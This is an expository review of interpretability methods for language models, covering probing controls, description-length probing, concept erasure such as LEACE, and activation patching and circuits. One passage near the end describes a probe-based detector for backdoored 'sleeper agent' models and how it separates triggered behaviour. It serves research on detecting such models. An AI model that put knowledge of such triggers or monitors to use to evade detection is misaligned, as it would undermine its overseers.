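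The two ends are equal, so the middle must equal them too, which means the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that f is injective, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved this for standard transformers, trained or not. So an untrained network encodes just as much about parts of speech as a trained one. "How much does this network encode?" is therefore a poor question, because the answer depends on the language and is the same for every injective network. The argument also accounts for Zhang and Bowman's result. A perfect probe with unlimited data would remove the remaining three-point gap.

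As an alternative to control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues proposed *control functions*, which alter the activations and leave the labels alone. Their control function c replaces the activation vector of a word in its sentence with a fixed vector for that word, removing the context. The *gain* is what the original activations add:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

For English, the loss was 0.39 bits with fixed word vectors and 0.23 with BERT's activations, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). The estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages, and as low as −0.13 bits for Turkish. A true gain cannot be negative, because anyone who has R can compute c(R). The probes had learned less from BERT's activations than from the fixed vectors, even though each estimate came from the best of 50 probes. So even researchers who want to measure only the total amount of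 information are partly measuring how easy it is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should define and measure ease of extraction, but did not attempt it.

They also objected to control tasks themselves. The ideal solution to a control task is a table that returns the tag each word had in the training data, so choosing probes by selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, but memorising words is part of knowing a language. As for "Systems", the multilayer probe made fewer mistakes overall, so by their reasoning the linear probe misrepresents the activations more often.

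I don't think this last reply settles the matter. The number of errors shows how well a probe does the task, whereas Hewitt and Liang wanted to know who had done the work, the network or the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, restored that distinction by rearranging the same formulas:

loss(q) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A low loss can result from informative activations, which make I(T; R) large, or from a probe that has learned the task well, which makes KL(p ‖ q) small.

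Zhu and Rudzicz then compared the two controls. If both use differences in loss, the error in each is, up to a constant, the probe's KL divergence on the real task minus its divergence on the control. They concluded that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. However, their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels violate this assumption because they depend on the word, which can be identified from the activations.

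The experiments are also less decisive than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this high agreement because the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion was no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. Both criteria supported the same rules of thumb, such as preferring smaller probes in most cases. But a researcher choosing a single best probe could easily get a different answer from each criterion.

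### Counting the probe's effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the number of bits needed, since a label to which the probe gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so communicating it takes bits too. The total, the *description length*, is small only if the probe is both accurate and easy to specify or learn.

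Voita and Titov estimated it in two ways. The *variational code* pays for the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that sender and receiver agreed on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the code length for the weights, and the second is the code length for the labels y given the activations x. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that this total is an upper bound on the description length.

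The *online code* avoids sending any weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ (probability that the latest probe gives to each later label)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block.

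This example uses 16 yes-or-no labels and two sets of activations, A and B. The table shows the probability the latest probe gives to each correct label, and the resulting loss.

| Labels | Probability with A | Bits with A | Probability with B | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (no probe yet) | 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 9–16 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 1.22 |
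| Total | | 4.7 | | 9.2 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 16 bits. After training on all 16 labels, the probes might be equally accurate on A and B, but B takes almost twice as many bits because its pattern needs more examples to learn.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two large hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on the control task. The variational codelength was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control task, and the online codelength was 96 and 515. The two tasks therefore differed by less than six points in accuracy but more than fivefold in codelength. Across ten probe settings, codelengths were stable while accuracies were not. Voita and Titov also note that earlier researchers had limited the probe's effort indirectly, Zhang and Bowman by reducing its training data and Hewitt and Liang by reducing its size.

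Sender and receiver must still agree on the form of the probe. Depending on the code, they must also agree either on the distribution α or on how to train the probe and divide the data into blocks. A codelength therefore measures how hard the property is for a particular kind of classifier to learn, which may differ from how hard it is for the rest of the network to read.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) measures a probe's accuracy and complexity separately. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe in the family is both more accurate and simpler. If we measure complexity by accuracy on the control task, the probe with two hidden layers in Hewitt and Liang's results with dropout is not Pareto optimal. It scored 97.4% on the real task and 94.1% on the control task, while the probe with one hidden layer scored 97.5% and 93.4%. Plotting the optimal probes gives a frontier, and a representation whose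 frontier lies above another's is better at every level of complexity.

Frontiers can cross, so researchers may want a single number. *Pareto Probing* proposes the hypervolume, which in two dimensions is the area under the frontier:

hypervolume = ∫ a(c) dc, for c from 0 to C

where a(c) is the best accuracy of any probe with complexity up to c. The area is finite only if there is an upper limit C, and the choice of C can decide the result. Say that representation A allows 90% accuracy from complexity 2 upwards, B allows 95% from complexity 6 upwards, and both allow nothing below that. With C = 10, A has an area of 0.90 × 8 = 7.2 and B only 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. With C = 1,000, A has 898 and B has 944, so the ranking reverses. The frontier also depends on the measure of complexity, which could be the number of hidden units, the rank of a matrix or the ability to memorise.

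### Fixing in advance what a probe may compute

Pimentel and colleagues named Xu and colleagues (2020) as possibly the only earlier attempt to define ease of extraction. Xu and colleagues' *usable information* changes the definition of information itself. The researcher first chooses a family V of permitted probes, and then computes

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach with the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without them. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, a network can increase usable information by processing its input, which the data-processing inequality rules out for ordinary information.

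For example, suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the property is whether they have the same sign. The mutual information is 1 bit, because the activations determine the property. But a linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. If the next layer multiplies the two activations, the product is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they don't. A linear probe can read that, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. This increase matches the intuition that trained networks do something for parts of speech that random ones do not. But the definition also makes every result relative to the probe family V, and it gives no reason to prefer linear probes to any other family.

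The *architectural bottleneck principle*, which Pimentel and another group of colleagues proposed in 2022, bases the probe's power on the network instead of the researcher's taste. It gives the probe the same architecture as the component that receives the activations. If an attention head reads a layer, for example, the probe should be able to compute what an attention head could compute, and nothing more. In the notation above, V is the set of functions that the component could compute with any weights.

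The researcher still has to choose what the probe imitates, because many heads and layers in a transformer read the same activations. The choice could be one of these or a longer stretch of the network. A probe that may imitate all the remaining layers together can be very powerful again. The researcher also trains the probe's weights, whereas the real component's weights are fixed. The result shows what such a component could read, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

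### Problems with the controls and the test data

Control tasks rest on the idea that accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. They also tried replacing the separate classifier with a trained prefix of up to 200 artificial words, which gets the frozen model to output the tag itself.

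| Method | Real task, trained | Control task, trained | Real task, random | Control task, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |

Accuracy on the control task fell sharply for all three methods when the weights were random, so it depends on the representation as well as on the probe. A probe must recognise a word before it can return the tag it memorised, and some activations make words easier to recognise than others. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers had relied on the same fact. Low selectivity can therefore come from a probe that memorises well or from a representation in which words are easy to recognise.

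The two standard controls also give conflicting results for prompting. On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe. But on the random model it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least on its own. Li and colleagues trusted the comparison with the random model. Prompting was also the most accurate method on the trained model, so it isn't simply a weak probe. It works by steering the network's own computation, which may be impossible with random weights.

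The test data may partly explain the random-encoder result. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. In one standard part-of-speech dataset, by their count, a probe could get 97% of the test items right by remembering a single label for each. When they removed such items, a multilayer probe's accuracy fell from about 97% to 84% on BERT and from about 83% to 49% on a randomly weighted BERT, which widened the gap between the two from about 14 points to 35.

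Removing memorisable items hurt the random network more than BERT in 11 of the 17 datasets. But memorisation only partly explains the random network's performance. On the filtered data, a linear probe predicting whether two words were grammatically connected scored 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with the random network. Four other datasets had few memorisable items before filtering.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether description length is needed at all. For a simple probe with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, the standard approximation to the number of bits needed to describe the probe depends only on the number of parameters and examples. It is therefore the same for a trained and a random network, so any difference in codelength comes from how well the probe fits. This is a reasonable point about linear probes, but Voita and Titov used large multilayer probes, whose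 effective complexity can vary with the activations. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their argument is not a general criticism of the method.

A better control might replace random labels with a rule as learnable as the real one. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on small programs that move a robot around a grid, showing it only the first and last states, and probed for the states in between. As a control, they also trained the same probe to predict the states that the commands would produce if they had different meanings. If the probe does better on the true meanings, this is evidence that the language model learned them, provided that the alternative meanings are no harder to learn. Jin and Rinard express this condition as two inequalities between accuracies and prove that the conclusion follows. Their results supported the claim that the model had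 learned the true states.

This answers the complaint that control tasks favor probes that memorize poorly, because neither set of labels is arbitrary. But it requires a precise alternative to the true rules. Researchers can write new rules for a programming language, but it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were a verb. Belinkov notes a related limitation, that the original control tasks suit properties of words but are hard to extend to properties of whole sentences.

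### Choosing probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one measure. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works, with control tasks and random networks as baselines, and suggest using description length to weigh accuracy against complexity. They also ask researchers to report results for all layers, not only the best one, and to repeat experiments with different random seeds and data splits. They advise caution when a linear probe fails but a multilayer one succeeds. The multilayer probe may have computed the property itself, which is also a concern with the alignment maps used with interventions. Another possibility is that the researcher labelled the wrong property, as happened with early probes for the board in a network trained on the game Othello.

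How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its builders took prompts asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous, some answered "yes" and others "no", and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. The resulting direction separated triggered from normal behaviour with an area under the ROC curve above 99%, where 50% is chance, although the builders used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour to find it. A safety monitor only has to raise the alarm at the right time, so it doesn't matter much whether the network already represented the distinction or the probe computed it. But the trained-in behaviour may have been unusually easy to detect. The builders suggest that the two groups of activations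 lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

The dispute has become more acute with *verbalisers*, language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. These are far more powerful than any probe from 2019. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies found that existing verbalisers often reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and infer the answer from that text, a severe form of the shortcut that worried Hewitt and Liang.

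## Erasing information to see whether it is used

A network can encode a property that does not help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected 69,652 sentence pairs with both main verbs in the past tense from a standard collection of 392,702. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a network choose between the answers. They made similar selections in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

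The table gives the accuracy of probes on one of these kinds, a recurrent network. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained on pairs where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the word vectors started out random, the probes for tense scored only 63.8% and 63.1%, which is still above chance and nearly the same for the two kinds of training data. In an artificial task, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately when the network had fewer units.

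Researchers can apply Harding's test for use through *concept erasure*, which changes the activations so that a given class of probes can no longer predict the property.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT's ability to predict words. They erased properties by iterative nullspace projection, a procedure from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*:

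1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activation vectors.
2. Remove from every vector its component along the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

For a probe with one direction w, the second step replaces each activation vector h with

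h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

If h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w·h = 2 and w·w = 1, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score for h′ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Every other vector also scores 0 after the projection, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. Other directions may still encode the property, so the procedure repeats.

Removing many directions can damage a network whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and without any intervention BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time.

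| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
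| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Erasing parts of speech or named entities did much more harm than removing random directions. Erasing phrase boundaries did no harm, although probes could read them with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property probes can read may not matter at a given layer.

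Elazar and colleagues concluded that grammatical relations matter too. The evidence is weak, because removing 738 random directions alone destroyed most of BERT's ability to predict words. When they hid the word to be predicted, erasing grammatical relations and removing random directions both left BERT with an accuracy of 4.67%.

The pattern of errors supports the result for parts of speech. When the word was hidden, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Erasing phrase boundaries from the last layer had no effect, but erasing them from the middle layers reduced accuracy when the word was hidden, so the result at the last layer doesn't mean that BERT never uses them.

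Word prediction draws on many properties at once, so Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that requires the property they erased. BERT had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". Erasing number from the subject reduced accuracy only when done at layers up to the eighth, and erasing it from the blank reduced accuracy only after the ninth. The information had apparently moved from the subject to the blank by then.

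They also found that BERT uses different directions for the number of nouns and of verbs. Erasing the directions learned from verbs had no effect at the subject, and erasing those learned from nouns had no effect at the blank. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number almost perfectly, but erasing its directions at the blank had little effect. Even a nearly perfect probe can therefore find directions that the model does not rely on.

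### Pushing activations to the other value

Erasure mostly tests whether performance gets worse. Changing a property to another value allows a more specific prediction, that the model will behave as if the input had that value. Harding's test for misrepresentation calls for this kind of edit.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) proposed AlterRep, which finds directions by iterative nullspace projection but reverses the vector's component along them instead of deleting it. In the example above, the component of h along w is (1.2, 1.6). Deleting it gives (0.8, −0.6). Reversing it gives (0.8, −0.6) − (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.4, −2.2) and changes the probe's score from 2 to −2. The method can also enlarge the reversed component, and the main experiments made it four times as large.

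They tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". If BERT's activations instead indicated that the verb was inside the clause, BERT should tend to make it agree with "officers".

Pushing the activations this way in the middle layers raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite push lowered it by at most 2 points, but BERT made few errors to begin with. In sentences that BERT had got wrong, it fell by up to 16 points. Probes could detect the clause boundaries in every layer, but only edits in the middle layers had the predicted effect.

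General damage is unlikely to explain these results. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause, as English grammar would predict. Editing random directions did not produce the same pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that a null result would be harder to interpret, because the later layers are non-linear and a linear edit may not match how they use the property.

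### Correlated properties and non-linear codes

A probe may rely on anything that correlates with its label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that this limits every method built on probes. Even in a setting designed to help the probe learn only the intended property, their probe gave some weight to other features.

Suppose the first of two activations is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second does the same for a neighbouring noun. If the two nouns usually agree in the training data, the probe might settle on w = (0.8, 0.6). The projection then has these effects:

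| Subject | Neighbour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Plural | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| Plural | Singular | (1, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) |

In the first case, the edit removed most of the information about the neighbour's number, which it should have left alone. In the second, it left most of the information about the subject's number, which it should have removed. Another round would erase both properties, because it would remove the only remaining direction.

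Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining the part of the model after the erasure. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, word-prediction accuracy recovered to 97.3%, which suggests that losing the tags could account for the damage. With grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed something else too. The 97.3% is higher than the original model's accuracy, so the retraining itself must have improved prediction, which makes the check lenient.

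Linear erasure can also remove too little. In the earlier example, the four points (±1, ±1) are labelled by whether their two activations have the same sign. The points with matching signs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have a mean of (0, 0), and so do the other two. A linear method therefore has no difference in means to erase, but a later layer could still compute every label.

Real activations contain non-linear codes as well. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors in 2020, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. BERT's layers can make such information linearly readable again. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible to the model, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

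An eraser can target non-linear probes instead. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a neural probe to choose the direction to remove, so the direction can differ from one vector to the next. But a more powerful probe may still recover the property. If an edited vector still identifies the word "boys", a probe can learn that "boys" is plural. To prevent every possible probe from recovering grammatical number, an eraser would have to remove everything from which number can be inferred, including the identity of the word.

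### What LEACE guarantees

For linear probes, one can compute an erasure directly instead of training a series of classifiers. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, relies on the theorem that a linear probe can do no better than a constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average activation vector. Convex losses include cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes.

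The reason is that a linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class average. If the loss is convex, its average over the class is at least as high as the loss at that average score. So if every class has the same average, the probe can't do better than giving every input that one score.

The erasure is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation vector, and W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the resulting component from x. This edit has the smallest mean squared change of any linear edit (with a constant term allowed) that gives the classes equal averages. For a property with two values, it removes at most one direction.

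The theorem explains why dozens of rounds of projection can be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing only the difference between class means hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of projection, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. In BERT, *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of nullspace projection for 18 part-of-speech tags removed 360 directions and probes still did better than guessing, whereas the LEACE method removed 17 directions. Parts of speech seemed to matter most at layer 6 when erased with nullspace projection, but at layer 11 when erased with LEACE.

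Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it to every layer in turn. The table shows how erasing part of speech this way affected language models' prediction loss, in bits per byte of text. SAL is an earlier linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between activations.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
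| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

The models clearly depend on something that both methods remove. Both methods can give the same guarantee, but for the smallest model in the table, the estimated effect is 1.04 bits with LEACE and 2.55 bits with SAL. *LEACE* attributes the difference to unnecessary changes SAL makes to the representations. LEACE's estimate may still be too high, since the smallest change in squared distance need not be the one that affects later layers least.

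The guarantee also leaves room for a linear classifier to predict the property better than chance. On the four points above, both classes have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing, yet a straight line can put three of the four on the correct side. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often a score ranks a member of one group above a member of the other. Suppose one group scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, while the other always scores 0. Both averages are 0, but a member of the first group ranks higher 90% of the time.

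Equal averages over a whole dataset can also hide differences within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that gender might be protected across all professions but still predictable among nurses. The four points illustrate this if the second coordinate is +1 for nurses and −1 for engineers, and the label is gender. Within each profession, the first coordinate separates men from women perfectly, but in opposite directions. A network that processes the two professions differently could still use gender after the erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore contrasts LEACE's overall guarantee with a constraint that holds within each category of the task. It also examines SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's guarantee and preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label the researcher chooses, but not necessarily other properties.

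### Measuring how complete and selective an edit is

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure directly. They edited BERT's representation of the subject's grammatical number, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They examined the edited activations with separate *validation probes*, trained on data in which the subject's number was independent of the number of the noun before the blank.

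*Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the intended property. For a push to the other value, it is the probability that the validation probe gives to that value. For erasure, the goal is equal probabilities for all k values:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. If the probe gives 80% to plural and 20% to singular after an erasure, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

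*Intervention selectivity* (distinct from unit selectivity and probe selectivity) measures how little the edit changed another property, here the number of the noun before the blank. It is 1 if the validation probe's probabilities for that property stay the same. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and intervention selectivity (S), 2CS / (C + S), so an edit that does nothing scores 0 even though its selectivity is 1. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

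| Method | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, another linear eraser | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (linear push) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Non-linear push (most reliable of three) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The non-linear methods adjust the activations until a multilayer probe predicts the other value. They were more reliable than the linear push in layers 1 to 9 but did much more collateral damage in the last layer. No method was reliable in every layer.

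This brings back the problem of choosing a probe. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers who intervene through probes must decide in advance whether to look for single neurons, linear directions or non-linear codes. If a linear edit in layer 4 has no effect, BERT may not use number there, or it may store number in a form that the edit missed. If a non-linear edit does have an effect, the effect may come from the change to number or from damage to something else. Validation probes can help distinguish these cases, but researchers have to choose those too. Canby and colleagues used multilayer probes for validation and found that linear probes gave the same ranking of methods in each layer.

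The low completeness of the erasers is harder to interpret. If a validation probe assigned 90% probability to "plural" for every erased vector, its output would contain no information about the subject, but completeness would be only 0.2. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is erasure itself. No English sentence has a subject without a number, so there is no real example of what an erased vector should look like. The rest of BERT wasn't trained on such vectors, so some of the damage after an erasure may occur because they are unfamiliar. Activation patching copies activations from a run on another real input, so it doesn't require an invented vector.

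## Swapping activations to measure a component's effect

*Activation patching* runs a network on two inputs, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model continues with "Rome":

1. Run the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
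2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and see how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The choice of the second prompt determines which components the experiment can detect. These two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a component that responds to the sentence's language would have nearly the same activation in both runs, and swapping it would change little. To find that component, a researcher could patch in activations from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt.

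### Total and indirect effects

Patching measures effects defined in *causal mediation analysis*, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause acts. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Aspirin is then a *mediator* of the drug's effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and its output.

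They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio

y = P(anti-stereotypical word) / P(stereotypical word)

For this prompt, the probability of "he" was 3.1% and that of "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", y rose to about 13.1. Let u be the original prompt, u′ the changed one, and y(u, z(u′)) the ratio on the original prompt when component z has the activation it takes on the changed one. Then, for one prompt,

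total effect = y(u′) / y(u) − 1

indirect effect = y(u, z(u′)) / y(u) − 1

direct effect = y(u′, z(u)) / y(u) − 1

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. If patching one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that neuron's indirect effect would be 1. The direct effect is the effect of changing the prompt while keeping the neuron at its original activation, so it includes every route that bypasses the neuron.

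Over 2,873 prompts, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the bias came from training. To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" for sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Patching 10 well-chosen heads had as much effect as patching all 144. Many of the other heads reduced the effect and could cancel out heads that increased it. The heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, which suggests that they worked mostly independently.

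### Building a circuit from patches

A list of influential heads does not show how they work together. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour, *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". A simple algorithm for this task finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

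They measured performance by the difference between the two names' *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For patching, they used the same sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name.

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of a head, so it can't distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed *path patching*, which delivers the changed activation only to chosen recipients. They started at the output and worked backwards:

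| Question | Heads found | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads directly raise the correct name's score? | Three name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Which heads control what the name movers attend to? | Four S-inhibition heads | Reduce attention to "John" |
| Which heads supply the S-inhibition heads? | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |

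Patching shows that a head matters, but assigning it a role takes further tests. To check whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also tested what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Patching in activations with altered position information did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but not its position did less than 8% as much. So these heads mostly pass on where the repeated name was, not which name it was.

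The finished *circuit*, the part of the network said to produce the behaviour, contains 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' activations with averages, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They did not replace the activations of the MLPs, the layers between the attention layers.

If GPT-2 small avoids repeated names, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" too should make the model wrongly prefer "John" more often. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of cases where it did so from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas adding a similar sentence about John instead lowered the share to 0.4%. This supports the account more than another patch on the original sentences would, though Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

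### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the ablated model revealed eight *backup name movers*, which now wrote the correct name. Before the ablation, four had behaved much like name movers, while others had attended to both names or copied the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because dropout switched off parts of it during training.

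*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar self-repair in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another. This makes it unclear whether the component responsible for the output is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates. Ablation alone could also make an important layer look unimportant, though Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the compensation was only about 70%, which leaves a visible effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across ordinary training text even when single heads were ablated, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

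Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component, so compensation need not mean that a dormant component switches on. Suppose one component adds 3 to the correct answer's score and another subtracts 1 in response, so together they add 2. If a researcher removes the first, the second has nothing to oppose and contributes 0. The score falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no backup has taken over.

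To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the activation of an upstream component gradually, on a scale λ. At λ = 1 it keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its value on a paired input with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. The proposed law for another component's contribution is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the upstream signal, and γ is negative for a component that opposes it. In the example above, own is 0 and γ is −1. In four language models judging statements true or false, 68 of the 81 directions tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all of them as counterweights.

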